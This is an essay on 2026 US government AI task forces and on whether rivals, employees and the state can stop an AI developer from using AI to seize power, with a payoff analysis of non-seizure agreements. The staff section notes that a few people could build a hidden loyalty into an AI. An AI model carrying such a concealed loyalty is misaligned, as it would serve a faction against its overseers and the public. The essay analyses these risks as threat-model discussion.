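On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders come from the FTC, the Defense Department and the federal personnel office. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and nothing published at its launch gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

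The task force's first official meeting, on October 15, started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force will commission a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last area could include who controls a company's models, though nobody has said it will. The task force is also building a system through which companies must warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

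These warnings could protect a developer by helping the government stop a rival's dangerous system before it harmed anyone. But they could also show a president which company was ahead, and so which one to pressure or take over.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Coordination can make prosecutions more consistent, but it also makes it easier for a few officials to protect a friendly company or go after an unfriendly one.

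### Do rivals, staff and the state keep each other in check?

One reason to doubt that any one developer could dominate the others is that rivals, staff and governments would try to stop it.

Rivals are currently the strongest check on any one developer's power, since even Anthropic's lead with Mythos was only several months. But a lead matters more if AI speeds up research. If research went three times as fast, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at today's pace, and the leader could use its best model to go faster still. Rivalry also has a downside, since companies have stronger reasons to hurry when they are more evenly matched.

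Staff have stopped their employers before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and no protest on that scale stopped it. Employees also can't refuse to take part in something they don't know about, and building a hidden loyalty into an AI might take only a few people. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI is weak evidence that employees can restrain a company's leader, because they used their power to protect him from his board.

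The state can stop a developer. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models this year, and the FTC and California are pursuing OpenAI. A company that openly prepared a coup would probably face soldiers before it had enough robots to resist them. The state is a weaker check if the developer and the president are on the same side. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that company heads will go along with Trump to protect their government contracts. It also predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies. Those investigations would be a real check, but they depend on fair elections, which a successful coup would end.

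Developers could also agree in advance that none of them would use AI to seize power. If the agreement held, everybody would keep a life that scores 100. A developer who would only lose their company if beaten, and so score 60, should prefer the agreement to a race unless their chance of winning is above 44%. One who would go to prison, and so score 20, should prefer it unless their chance is above 62%. At most two of the four developers can have a chance above 44%, so at least two should want the agreement. But if all four overestimate their chances at 50%, those who expect only to lose their companies will refuse it, while those who expect prison will still sign. Fear of losing makes developers more willing to sign an agreement, but it also makes them race faster if there isn't one.

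In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggested part of such an agreement. He counted AI companies among the groups that might seize power, and proposed that these companies publicly promise not to build up military hardware in private or let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. The accord he signed eight months later includes neither promise.
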